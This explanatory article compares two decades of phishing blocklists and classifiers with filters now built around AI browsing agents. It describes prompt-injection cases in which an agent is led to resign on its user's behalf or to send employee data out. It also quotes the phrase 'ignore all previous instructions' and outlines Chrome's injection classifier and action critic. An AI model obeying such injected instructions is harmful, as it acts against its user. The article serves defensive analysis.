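# What two decades of phishing detection teach about guarding AI agents

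## What are phishing filters, and what does a filter in front of an AI agent do?

In phishing, an attacker impersonates a party the victim trusts, such as a bank or a shop, to get the victim to reveal a secret or do something they would do only for that party. Mail services and browsers run filters that try to stop phishing before the victim gives anything away. Software companies now build similar filters for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a user's task by taking actions such as clicking, typing, sending mail or paying.

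Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, engineers at Google, defined phishing broadly in their 2010 paper *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages*. They count as phishing any page that claims without permission to act for a third party, in order to confuse viewers into doing something they would trust only the real party with. They note that this is closer to "web forgery", the phrase in Firefox's interface, than to the usual idea of stealing personal information. By this definition, a page that carries a software company's logo and offers an unknown program to download is phishing even if it never asks for a password. The definition depends on what the viewer is misled into doing, and it doesn't require the viewer to be a person.

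### One attack and the filters in its path

In the spring of 2009, a single campaign against Bank of America customers accounted for about 51,000 phishing pages, roughly half of those in Google's data. The pages were identical copies spread over hundreds of domains. Each address began with the bank's own domain name and ended in a random, unrelated domain.

An attack like this usually starts with a lure, an email with a link in it. If a mail filter sends the message to the spam folder, most recipients will never see it. If the message gets through and someone clicks the link, the browser checks the address against a blocklist, a published list of addresses known to be malicious. According to text/plain's *Cloaking, Detonation, and Client-side Phishing Detection* (2024), Microsoft's Edge uses Defender SmartScreen for this, while Chrome, Firefox and many related browsers use Google's Safe Browsing.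 If the address is on the list, the browser shows a warning or refuses to load the page. If it isn't, the page opens, and some browsers then examine the page itself for signs of forgery, an idea that goes back to Internet Explorer 7. If no check catches the page and the visitor enters a username and password, the attacker uses them to log in to the real bank.

At Google, a classifier adds most of the entries to the blocklist. A classifier is a trained model that scores an address, page or message and flags it when the score passes a threshold. In 2009, Google's system received about five million addresses a day from spam in Gmail and about a thousand more from users' reports. It discarded many of these early, fetched pages from the rest, and scored each page between 0 and 1 on its address, hosting and content. It added high-scoring pages to the blocklist automatically, except for popular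 sites, which a person checked first because a mistake would affect so many visitors. The system scored half of all addresses within 76 seconds of receiving them.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Whether a filter is any good comes down to four counts. Whittaker and colleagues reported them for about 1.5 million pages that Google collected in the first two weeks of August 2009:

| | Flagged as phishing | Not flagged | Total |
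|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing pages | 15,585 | 1,382 | 16,967 |
| Harmless pages | 166 | 1,498,943 | 1,499,109 |

The detection rate (also called recall) is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, here 15,585 out of 16,967, or about 92%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 166 out of roughly 1.5 million, or one page in 9,000. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 99%. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are malicious, about 1.1% in this sample. Precision falls when the base rate falls, even if the classifier stays the same.

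These numbers are very good, but the real detection rate was probably somewhat lower than the first one. Google used its own blocklist, as it stood ten days after the collection ended, to decide which pages were phishing. Any phishing page Google hadn't found by then counts in the table as a harmless page correctly left alone.

A detection rate is not very informative without a false alarm rate, since a filter that flags every page catches all the phishing. In *Phinding Phish*, Cranor, Egelman and colleagues tested ten anti-phishing toolbars at Carnegie Mellon University. SpoofGuard, a browser extension from Stanford, did very well at identifying fraudulent sites but also flagged a large fraction of the legitimate ones. Lowering a filter's threshold catches more phishing but raises more false alarms, and users who see too many false alarms learn to click through the correct warnings too.

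### From toolbars to agents

The early filters were toolbars that users added to their browsers. eBay offered one that helped bidders avoid known fraudulent sites, and the internet provider EarthLink released ScamBlocker, which Datamation noted was similar. By May 2004 EarthLink was getting up to 40,000 calls a day from worried customers. Simpson (2004), in *RE: Phishing*, a post to a security mailing list, compared ScamBlocker to antivirus signatures because it could react only to sites already on EarthLink's list, and feared that it might give users a false sense of security. SpoofGuard, listed among the lab's defences in Stanford Security Lab's *Stanford Anti-Phishing Browser Extensions*, dates from the same year. In 2006 phishing protection became part of the browser with Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2, and Mozilla's *Firefox 2 Phishing Protection Effectiveness Testing* compared the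 two on 1,040 reported addresses. Google switched on its automatic classifier in November 2008. Browsers with a built-in agent came much later. OpenAI launched one, Atlas, in October 2025 and withdrew it after ten months, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed Atlas users to a desktop app and a Chrome extension. By October 2026 ChatGPT could fill in forms and send messages in a user's open Chrome tabs, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*. In December Google opened auto browse, Chrome's own agent, to subscribers on a cheaper plan in the United States and India, according to McNeal (2026), in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*.

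### An agent buys a television

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a television. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which such an agent works. The agent sends the content of the current page and the user's request to a language model, which returns one instruction, such as to click the button labelled "Continue". The agent carries out the instruction, the page changes, and the loop starts again. To buy the television, the agent repeats this loop as it searches, looks through the results, opens a product page, goes to the shopping cart, fills in an address form and pays. The product descriptions, customer reviews and advertisements on those pages can all become input to the model, and any of them can influence the next click.

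How much an attacker can gain depends partly on where the agent runs. An agent installed as an extension in the user's browser has access to the accounts the user is already logged in to. An agent that runs in an isolated browser on a remote computer starts with no logged-in accounts, although the user may enter a password during the task.

The television example is real. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents behave on fraudulent websites, traced what happened after a Google search for "rolling tv on wheels". The top sponsored result offered one for A$124.25. After about a second, its landing page redirected to a different domain, where a shop using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI had cut the price to $86.53 and displayed counters suggesting that stock was running out. The shop called itself a "Trusted Store" and showed four fake certifications. ALDI sells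 no such television. An agent that completes this checkout has followed its instructions exactly and sent the user's money to a fraudster. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reported that a coalition of banks fears such tools could expose card details and weaken payment security.

### Two ways to mislead an agent

The fake ALDI shop is scam content, which deceives with false claims or terms and gives the agent no hidden or overriding instructions. It is also phishing, because it impersonates a real company. A shop with an invented name that takes the money and ships nothing would be scam content but not phishing.

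In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker places instructions in outside content to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack the company found in its own testing. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to write a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the instructions as genuine, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

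An injection pulls the agent away from the user's task, whereas scam content can do its damage while the agent stays on it. In practice attackers mix the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 injection that reads like a dull follow-up email from a colleague about restructuring. Its action items include a statement that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, followed by a request to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. A filter that searches for crude commands such as "ignore all previous instructions" would miss this email. To catch it, the filter would have to work out that the claim of authorization is false, which OpenAI argues is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

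### Where a filter can sit

A filter can sit at two points around an agent. An input filter checks content before the agent reads it. In the television case, it would examine the search results, the redirecting page and the shop. An action check examines the agent's actions before they take effect, and the most important one to check would be the click on the payment button.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes filters on both the inputs and the actions of Chrome's agent. On the input side, a classifier checks every page the agent visits for prompt injection, while Safe Browsing and a second AI system on the user's device look for more traditional scams. The injection classifier runs at the same time as the agent's main model, so the agent may already be processing a page when the classifier finishes. If the classifier detects an injection,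 it blocks any action based on that page. On the action side, Google added a separate model called the User Alignment Critic, which approves or vetoes each proposed action based on whether it serves the user's stated goal. After a veto, the main model gets feedback and makes a new plan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. Under simpler rules, the agent must also ask the user before opening any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and it tries to pause before completing a purchase.

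The model's own training is a third line of defence. Google trains its Gemini models on known attacks. For Atlas, OpenAI built a language model that attacked a simulated copy of the agent and refined its injections over many attempts. OpenAI then retrained the agent on the attacks that had worked. The company says this kind of training defeats most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT. But training adds no separate check, so the model that reads an attack must also resist it.

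When a phishing filter misses an attack, the person it targets may still notice a strange address or an absurd price. A filter in front of an AI agent protects a language model instead of a person, and if the filter is also a language model, it may share that model's weaknesses.

Google designed its critic to receive only a description of the proposed action and none of the unfiltered web content, so that a malicious page cannot mislead it directly. This also leaves the critic with less context for judging the action. If the user asked for a television and the agent proposes to buy one from the fake ALDI, the purchase looks fine when judged by the user's goal alone. Wu and colleagues, whose agents fell for between 11% and 35% of the scam sites depending on the model, stress that an agent can do harm without departing from its task. If the input filters have also missed the shop, the only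 safeguard left is the pause before payment, and the person who has to approve the purchase may have seen none of the pages that led to it.

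## How late do phishing blocklists arrive, and would a list protect an agent?

A blocklist can stop only pages its operator has already found. Before a browser can show a warning, someone has to report the page or a crawler has to find it. A person or a classifier then has to confirm that it is phishing, the operator has to publish the address, and the browser has to fetch the new entry. Until then, the page can collect passwords and payments.

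### Where the time goes

People who receive phishing emails are slow to report them. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found an average gap of 9.62 hours between the first email of a campaign and the first report from a victim. A classifier like Google's can score a page quickly, but it has to receive the address first.

Confirmation takes much longer when people do it. At PhishTank, a public site whose members vote on whether a reported page is phishing, the median review took over ten hours in March 2009 and over fifty hours in June, according to the site's statistics. Operators can't skip confirmation, because one wrong entry blocks an honest site for every user of the list. Automated checks can also be delayed, for instance when a page shows harmless content to crawlers (cloaking).

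The last delay is between the list's operator and the browser. For years Chrome compared each address with a copy of the list on the user's device. The copy holds shortened hashes, which are fingerprints computed from addresses, and the browser contacts Google's server only when a fingerprint matches, according to Google's *Local List Mode*. Google (2024) put the time between updates at 30 to 60 minutes, so a new entry would reach the average browser 15 to 30 minutes after publication. That delay matters little for a page that stays up for a week, but it matters a lot for one that stays up for ten minutes. Even if Google listed the ten-minute page the moment it opened, a browser that updates every 30 minutes would have a one-in-three chance of getting the entry before the page disappeared, and one that updates every hour would have a one-in-six chance.

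### How late the lists were

Sheng and colleagues (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, tested eight anti-phishing toolbars on 191 phishing pages that were less than 30 minutes old. Most of the toolbars caught fewer than 20% of the pages at first. Twelve hours later, each blocklist included between 47% and 83% of the pages. By then many of the attacks were over, since 63% of the campaigns lasted less than two hours. Two tools that also used heuristics, which are rules for judging the page itself, caught significantly more at the start. The pages that the heuristics caught still took a long time to appear on the blocklists, so these early detections did little to protect people using other tools.

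An earlier test had much better results. In December 2006 and January 2007, Ludl, McAllister and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Techniques to Detect Phishing Sites*, took 10,000 addresses from PhishTank and checked them against Google's and Microsoft's servers every 20 minutes. At the first check, Google's list recognised almost 90% of the roughly 3,600 pages that were still online and for which both servers had given an answer, and 64% of all 10,000 addresses. The test used only addresses that PhishTank's members had already verified, which gave Google extra time to find the same pages. Google's good result on pages that had been around for a while is therefore consistent with the 2009 finding that most lists were poor on pages that had just opened.

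Ludl and colleagues also found that a page missing from the list at first usually stayed missing. Of the 438 live pages that Google didn't recognise at the first check, it later added only 84, which took 9.3 hours on average.

Neither study could measure how many people had visited the pages in the meantime. Oest and colleagues could, because many phishing pages load logos and scripts from the company they imitate, and the company's servers record a request each time someone opens such a page. The researchers worked with a large financial firm, which *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) identifies as PayPal, and analysed a year of visits to 404,628 phishing addresses. They counted visitors as victims if their accounts later showed an intrusion or a fraudulent payment.

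In the average attack, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit and the last. The phishing page's address appeared in an anti-phishing feed just under nine hours after the first visit, and by then the page had drawn 63% of its victims. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. These numbers come from attacks on one company, and the method covered only 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at it. An attack left no trace in the company's records if the attacker copied the logo to their own server and never sent victims back to the real site.

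Lee and colleagues covered far more brands. For five months they followed 286,237 phishing addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that pools reports, and revisited each one every 30 minutes until three visits in a row failed. The median page lasted 5.46 hours, but the mean was 54 hours because a minority of pages stayed up for weeks. Google Safe Browsing listed only 18.4% of the addresses. It took a median of 5.8 hours to list them, though some very late entries raised the average to 4.5 days.

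Lee and colleagues measure from the moment the APWG lists a page, so they miss anything that happened earlier. They call this missing period minimal and cite Oest and colleagues in support. But that study found a gap of nearly nine hours before detection, and most of the victims were caught during that time.

I would be cautious about another of their figures too.

The researchers report that 83.93% of phishing sites were already down before Google listed them. One passage suggests that they compared takedown times with the average time to listing, 108.73 hours, which is nearly twenty times the median. If so, the figure exaggerates how often the list came too late. The sites that Google did list stayed up for a median of 7.86 hours, somewhat longer than the median time to listing.

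### A 21-hour attack

Suppose a phishing page gets visits at a steady rate for 21 hours, and browsers start to warn people at hour 16, when the warnings that Oest and colleagues measured reached their full effect. Then 16/21 of the visits, or about 76%, happen before the warnings start. Each hour cut from the delay would protect about another 5% of visits.

This understates the warnings' effect, because they don't all start at once. One hour after detection, attacks in the study kept about 72% of their original effectiveness. They kept 44% after two hours and less than 10% from the seventh hour. If we interpolate linearly between these points and assume 5% for the last five hours, the attack still gets about 57% of the victims it would have had without warnings. The nine hours before detection account for 43 of those 57 percentage points. Protecting those people requires finding the page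 sooner, because faster delivery to browsers only helps after detection.

The model is crude, as it implies that three-quarters of the victims arrive before detection, while the real share was 63%. One likely reason for the gap is that some people never saw a warning. Samsung's browser accounted for 8% of victim traffic and had no phishing detection, as far as the researchers knew.

### Google's real-time checks

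In March 2024, Google began checking addresses in real time against the list on its own server for everyone using Chrome's standard protection. At launch, Li and Bawa (2024), who managed the product, forecast in *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* that this would block 25% more phishing attempts.

Their reason for the change was that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes. In its technical announcement, Google instead said that most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes, which is a claim about the median rather than the mean, and the two differ tenfold in Lee and colleagues' data. Google didn't explain in either announcement how it counted. Both announcements cover malware and other unsafe sites as well as phishing, and a crawler that returns every 30 minutes can't measure a ten-minute lifetime, so the two sets of numbers may conflict less than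 they seem to.

Google's *Real Time Mode* sets out the procedure:

1. The browser looks for the address in a stored collection of sites that are probably harmless. If it finds a match, it skips the live check and uses only the downloaded list of threats.
2. Otherwise, it computes fingerprints of the address and sends the first four bytes of each to Google's server, unless it has a recent answer stored.
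3. The server returns the full fingerprints of any known dangerous pages that begin with those bytes.
4. The browser compares them with its own and treats the page as unsafe if one matches. If the request fails, it goes back to the downloaded list.

Chrome sends the requests through a separate company, Fastly, which removes the user's IP address so that Google can't connect a check to a person. A new entry takes effect as soon as it is on the server, and the server's list can be much longer than one that has to fit on a phone. But standard protection covers only sites Google has already confirmed as unsafe. Chrome's optional Enhanced protection also uses machine-learning models to judge sites Google hasn't confirmed.

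The 18.4% found by Lee and colleagues comes from the older, downloadable list, so it probably understates the protection Chrome users get now, though we can't tell from it by how much.

The newest test, in *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026), used Chrome itself with Enhanced protection on. In October 2026, the researchers watched a public stream of newly issued website certificates and ran an AI investigator on the 552,809 sites they could reach. They checked its findings by hand and confirmed 4,042 scam sites. An automated copy of Chrome visited each site as soon as the investigator flagged it. Chrome warned about 16.3% of the sites at first and 33.0% within seven days. The researchers reported every site to Google and the other list operators straight away, so the seven-day figure is probably higher than it would be for scams that nobody reports.

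The results were much better for phishing in the usual sense. Chrome initially flagged 44.1% of the 934 sites that tried to steal login details, but only 7.9% of the others. That 44.1% is well above the early results from 2009, but the samples are too different to give the real-time check the credit. The gap between kinds of scam is wide:

| Kind of scam site | Flagged by Chrome at first | Flagged within seven days | Offline within seven days |
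|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bank or card company impersonation | 44.1% | 69.8% | 80.5% |
| Tech support | 34.2% | 58.4% | 67.1% |
| Online purchase | 12.5% | 26.7% | 30.9% |
| Travel, vacation and timeshare | 6.7% | 24.7% | 39.3% |
| Rental | 5.4% | 21.5% | 29.5% |

This is a problem for agents, because people might ask them to shop or book travel. The fake ALDI shop would probably count as an online purchase scam, and Chrome initially missed seven out of eight of those.

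### What a list can do for an agent

A blocklist is still worth having, because it takes little effort to check and rarely flags a legitimate site. Sheng and colleagues tried 15,345 legitimate addresses on the toolbars they were testing and found no false alarms, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about one in 5,000. Many victims also come from a few large attacks that stay up long enough for a blocklist to help. Oest and colleagues found that the top 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and that the largest campaign ran for 259 days on a single hacked domain.

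A developer can also program an agent to stop at every match, whereas people click through warnings. Google suggests asking the user for extra confirmation as one possible response. An agent that works in an ordinary browser may get these checks automatically, but if it fetches pages through its own software, the developer has to add them. Google's *How To Guides* describe a mode that sends every check to the server, for programs that can't store a list. Each check is slower in this mode, but the delay should matter less to an agent that already has to call a language model before every click.

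The choice of list matters a lot. Lee and colleagues checked the same phishing addresses against Google's list and seven others. OpenPhish, the best of the seven, contained about 6% of the addresses. Combining lists helps somewhat. In the test by Kaur and colleagues, the best of four protection tools flagged 20.1% of the scam sites at first, and all four together flagged 27.5%.

Blocklists work poorly when attackers use an address only once. Eight of the twenty largest campaigns that Oest and colleagues examined created a separate URL path for each visitor's IP address, so a list entry for one visitor's path doesn't protect any other visitor. The list's operator can block the whole host instead, but that also blocks a real business if the attacker has hacked its site. When the researchers reported some of these campaigns, the attackers had moved to new paths or subdomains by the time the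 old addresses reached the lists.

Blocklists are even less suited to stopping prompt injection. Suppose an attacker hides instructions for agents in a customer review on a large shopping site. The address belongs to the real shop, and no blocklist operator will block the shop because of one review. A live check of the address would therefore find nothing, and the browser skips that check anyway if the site is in its collection of probably harmless sites.

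A blocklist also doesn't help against attacks that consist only of an email. The message that made OpenAI's agent resign on the user's behalf worked through its text, so there was no malicious page to look up. When an email does contain a link, the agent needs to check every address the link passes through. Oest and colleagues matched thousands of reported phishing emails to the pages behind them and found that only 4% of the emails contained the final page's address, while the rest used redirects.

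Agents may also reach phishing pages sooner than people do. Someone who gets a phishing email in the morning might not open it until the evening, when the page may already be on a list. An agent that handles each message as it comes in could open the link within minutes, when the page is least likely to be listed. In the 21-hour example, if the attacker sends all the emails at the start, nearly all of the agents' visits, rather than 76%, would come before the list could block them.

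### Could an agent wait, or refuse new sites?

A developer could instead make the agent wait before opening unfamiliar links. With a 12-hour wait, only visits originally due in the first four hours of the 21-hour attack would still happen before hour 16. This would reduce the share of visits before hour 16 from 76% to 19%. A 16-hour wait would reduce it to zero.

But waiting only works for pages that end up on a list. In the test by Kaur and colleagues, Chrome had flagged 27% of the online purchase scams after a week, and 31% had gone offline, so at least 42% were still online and unflagged. A week's delay might be acceptable when buying a television, but not for a password reset or a ticket sale. Some reports also come from victims, so if every agent waited, those reports would come later too.

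Another option is to refuse very new domains. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains and concluded that attackers had registered 66% of them for phishing. The median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days for those domains and 86 days for the rest, which the researchers classed as legitimate domains that attackers had compromised. So if an agent refused every domain less than 16 days old, about half of the domains registered by attackers would be old enough to pass before a list caught them.

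The rule would do better than that in practice, because victims visit before detection, when the domain is younger. It would do especially well against phishing domains that imitate certain brands. Those imitating the US Postal Service, for example, typically reached the lists within a day or two of registration. But attackers could get around the rule by buying domains early and leaving them unused for a few weeks, and some kinds of domain cost as little as a dollar. The agent would also have trouble finding out how old a domain is. Using public registration records, Lim and colleagues could find a date for only 62% of the domains, and adding several other sources raised this to 76%.

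Refusing every new site would mostly block honest ones. Kaur and colleagues found 4,042 scams among 552,809 reachable sites with new certificates, so an agent that refused all of them would have turned away about 136 other sites for every scam. This ratio is only a rough guide, because older sites get new certificates too and an agent doesn't visit sites at random. An agent asked to buy a television can usually find an established shop, but one asked to register for an event on a site that opened last week would fail if it refused the site. A new shop would also get no business from agents until it was old enough to be allowed.

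A domain's age might be more useful for deciding when to look more closely. The AI investigator built by Kaur and colleagues clicks through a site, fills in forms with made-up details and searches the web for the company behind it. It took a median of 43.8 seconds per site and was right about 96% of the time on a test set of 3,051 sites. In the October run, the researchers checked 2,000 of the sites it had cleared and found one scam. At that rate it would have missed around 270 scams in the whole run, but an estimate based on a single miss is very rough. For a purchase from an unfamiliar shop, a 44-second delay is much easier to accept than a 12-hour wait. But the scammers in this test had no reason to prepare for the investigator. Its developers plan to release the code, and attackers will then be able to test their sites against it before launching them.

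## What can a classifier learn from a web address and a page?

Unlike a blocklist, a classifier can catch a phishing page that nobody has reported, because new phishing pages tend to resemble old ones. Much of the resemblance is in the address and the servers behind it, which software can examine before a person or an agent opens the page.

### From an address to features

Whittaker and colleagues give this example of a phishing address:

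`9794.myonlineaccounts2.abbeynational.co.uk.syrialand.com`

Abbey National was a British bank. A customer reading from the left sees the bank's name with its usual ending and may stop there. But the registered domain, `syrialand.com`, is at the right-hand end, and its owner can put any words in front of it.

A classifier works with features, which are numbers that describe the address. Most are 1 for yes or 0 for no. Google's classifier splits the address at every dot, slash or other punctuation mark and makes a feature of each word and its position, such as "the path contains 'login'" (the path is whatever follows the host name). Every new word adds a feature, so the system could produce more than a million different features in a month. It also checks for an unusually large number of parts before the registered domain (the example has five) and for a raw IP address, the numeric address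 of a computer, in place of a name. Other classifiers also use the length of the address.

More features come from public records. Registration records can show who registered the domain, when they did it, and which registrar (the company that sells domains) they used. The domain name system translates the domain into an IP address, which shows the network and country the site runs in.

In Google's data from April to July 2009, about 1.1% of all pages were phishing, so a single feature is informative if its share in the last column is far from 1.1%.

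| Feature | Phishing pages | Other pages | Share that is phishing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More than three parts before the domain | 62,383 | 934 | 98.5% |
| "signin" in the host name | 148 | 3 | 98.0% |
| Raw IP address | 2,341 | 33,208 | 6.6% |
| Password field on the page | 90,072 | 1,620,184 | 5.3% |
| "album" in the path | 31 | 83,184 | 0.04% |

The Bank of America campaign, whose pages all had long host names, strongly affects the first row, but the share would still be about 92% without those pages. A raw IP address makes a page six times as likely to be phishing, but 93% of the pages with one were harmless. A filter that blocked them all would be useless, so the classifier has to combine many weak signs.

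### Scoring one address by hand

Google's classifier combines them with logistic regression. It multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and converts the total *z* into a probability:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

In this invented example, the address is `www.login.northbank.com.quietmeadow.example/confirm`. Someone registered the domain last week and runs the site from a home broadband line. The weights below are also invented, but the constant matches Google's 1.1% base rate.

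| Feature | Weight | Running total *z* | Score so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant | −4.5 | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| More than three parts before the domain | +2.5 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| "confirm" in the path | +1.0 | −1.0 | 26.9% |
| "www" in the host name | −0.5 | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Domain registered within the past week | +1.5 | 0.0 | 50.0% |
| Site runs on a home broadband line | +2.0 | +2.0 | 88.1% |

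The final score is above 50%, the point at which Google's system marks a page as phishing. No single feature would have raised it that high. The total *z* is the logarithm of the odds, so each feature's weight multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the other features are. A weight of +2.5, for example, multiplies them by about 12.

In a real classifier, training sets the weights. Ma (2010), in *Learning to Detect Malicious URLs*, a thesis that reprints much of a 2009 conference paper, chose the weights that maximise

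Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) − γ Σ |*w*ⱼ|

Here *y*ᵢ is the correct label of training address *i*, malicious or harmless, and *x*ᵢ is its list of features. The first sum rises as the model gives more probability to the correct labels. The second penalizes large weights, and the constant γ sets how strongly. This pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. In one run, 3,962 of 30,783 features kept a nonzero weight.

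### How much the address gives away

Ma's classifiers used only the address and facts about its host. Ma deliberately left out the page's content, partly because it is safer not to open the page. On sets of 20,000 to 30,000 addresses, the classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time. The harmless addresses came from two web directories, Yahoo's and DMOZ, and the malicious ones from PhishTank or spam.

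Using many features greatly reduced the error rate. On addresses from Yahoo and PhishTank, four features that earlier studies had favoured gave an error rate of 10.1%. The rate fell to 2.3% with all the host features, including registration records, to 1.9% with the text of the address alone, and to 1.2% with everything combined. When Ma set the threshold so that only 0.1% of harmless addresses caused a false alarm, the full classifier missed 7.6% of the malicious ones. Blocklists alone missed 74.3% at the same false alarm rate.

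The learned weights make sense, too. Training picked out "account", "login", "signin", "banking" and three other path words that an earlier team had chosen by hand as signs of phishing. The classifier also learned to treat "com" in the middle of a host name, recent or missing registration dates, and home broadband connections as suspicious.

But some of what the classifier learned was specific to its data sources. A model trained on Yahoo and PhishTank had an error rate of 44% on addresses from DMOZ and spam, not much better than guessing. Training on all four sources brought the error back down to between 1% and 3.2%, depending on the test set.

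### Why the weights go stale

Phishers keep registering new domains and moving to new hosts, and a classifier has no weight for a word or network that wasn't in its training data. For *Identifying Suspicious URLs* (2009), Ma, Saul and colleagues collected about 20,000 addresses a day for 100 days from a large webmail provider and Yahoo's directory. Roughly a third were malicious. The number of features, such as words and networks, grew from 150,000 on the first day to 2.9 million. One new feature was the name of a marketing company that had registered 27 spam sites.

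They compared several ways of keeping a classifier up to date:

| Training | Error rate over the whole period |
|---|---:|
| Once, on a single day's addresses | 3.5% |
| Every day, on the previous day's addresses | just under 3% |
| Every day, on the previous 14 to 17 days' addresses | 1.8% |
| After every address | about 1% |

The model trained only once missed as many as 10% to 15% of the malicious addresses on some days. Daily retraining helped, but the computer had to load the whole training set each time, and its 4 GB of memory held only 14 to 17 days of data. Addresses that appeared in the morning also could not affect the model until the next day. The best method adjusted its weights after each address, so it could learn from the entire history without storing it. Memory is much cheaper now, but daily retraining would still have the same delay.

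The winning algorithm also keeps a confidence estimate for each weight, so it makes large changes to the weights of new features and small changes to those of familiar ones. This only works if the model can add features as they appear. When Ma and colleagues restricted it to the features from the first day, it did no better than the perceptron, a simple method from the 1950s.

### Google's classifier in daily use

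Google retrained its classifier once a day, on about ten million addresses from the previous three months. Labeling that many by hand would have taken far too long, so Whittaker and colleagues used Google's own blocklist, counting every page on it as phishing and every other page as harmless. They knew that some of these labels were wrong.

The model still caught about 92% of the phishing pages in August 2009, with very few false alarms, even though it had learned only from data up to 14 July. That seems to conflict with the rapid decay that Ma and colleagues found. One likely reason for the difference is that Google's model had learned from three months of data instead of a single day or a fortnight. It also used the pages' contents, which may change more slowly than their addresses.

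Labelling the training data with your own blocklist can create a feedback loop. If the classifier wrongly blocks a small bank's login page, the next day's training data includes that page as an example of phishing, and the new model becomes more likely to block similar banks. Missed phishing pages can reinforce errors too, because they go into the training data as harmless. To break such loops, people at Google checked the pages that users reported, both suspected phishing and suspected mistakes. These pages made up less than 1% of the system's input.

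Google also used at most 150 addresses per domain per week, so that one large attack couldn't dominate the training. Before releasing a model, it trained five more, leaving a different period of nearly three weeks out of each one's training data, and tested each on the period left out. Few attacks last that long, so this tested the models mostly on attacks they hadn't seen. The system released the new model only if precision and detection rate both averaged above 90% and the test on the most recent period also passed on its own.

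When the engineers tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, it did about as well as logistic regression. Performance seems to have depended mostly on the features and the quantity of data, and less on the choice of algorithm.

### Comparing the page with the brand it imitates

A phishing page has to look like the site it imitates and get the visitor to do something, and a classifier can find signs of both in the page. In Google's data, 87% of phishing pages had a password field, compared with 17.5% of other pages. Google's classifier also used the most distinctive words on the page, such as "online banking", and the share of links that led to other domains, since phishing pages often link to the real company's site.

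Features based on particular words work best for brands that phishers have already attacked. To avoid relying on such words, Marchal, Saari and colleagues (2015), in *Know Your Phish*, measured whether different parts of a page agree. The name in a real bank's domain usually also appears in the page's title, text and links, while a phishing page names the bank in its title and text but often has an unrelated registered domain. Their classifier used 212 features, none tied to a particular word or brand, and trained on only 5,567 pages. It caught 95.8% of 1,216 newer phishing pages and wrongly flagged 0.05% of 100,000 harmless English pages.

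Brand-based detectors first identify the brand that a page presents itself as, then check whether the page's domain belongs to that brand, as the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) explains. Phishpedia, for example, finds logos in a screenshot and matches them against a stored collection. Its reported accuracy was 99.2% on more than 30,000 pages, according to *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026). PhishIntention also interacts with the page to check whether it collects login details. *KnowPhish* (2024) expanded the collection to more than 20,000 likely targets and added a language model that looks for the brand in the page's text, in case the page has no logo.

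This approach is hard for a phisher to evade, because a page without the brand no longer impersonates anyone, and the phisher can't use the brand's real domain without breaking into it. The fake ALDI shop would fail this check if ALDI were in the collection. A fraudulent shop with an invented name would pass, because there is no real company to compare it with.

### Language models as detectors

A language model can make the same comparison without a stored collection of logos, because it learned many brands' domains in training. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, gave several models the address, code and screenshot of 19,131 phishing pages and 243 legitimate sites, each site from a different brand.

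| Detector | Phishing pages flagged | Legitimate sites flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT 4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% |
| Phishpedia | 35.2% | 2.5% |
| PhishIntention | 27.9% | 0.4% |

The older detectors did far worse than you would expect from Phishpedia's 99.2%. Their stored collections included only 53 of the 253 brands in the phishing set, but adding 190 more raised Phishpedia's detection rate only to 43%. The test was also harder than ordinary traffic in one respect, because the researchers grouped similar-looking pages and kept at most three from each group. A rare design therefore counted as much as one that phishers had copied thousands of times.

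The false alarm figures are much less certain. GPT 4.1 wrongly flagged seven of the 243 legitimate sites, which is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 6%. It also answered "uncertain" for 54. An agent that stopped whenever GPT 4.1 failed to clear a page would have refused a quarter of these legitimate sites. Both commercial models are old, and newer ones may do better. But Google's 2009 classifier flagged about one harmless page in 9,000, and a test with only 243 legitimate sites can't show whether any detector comes close to that rate.

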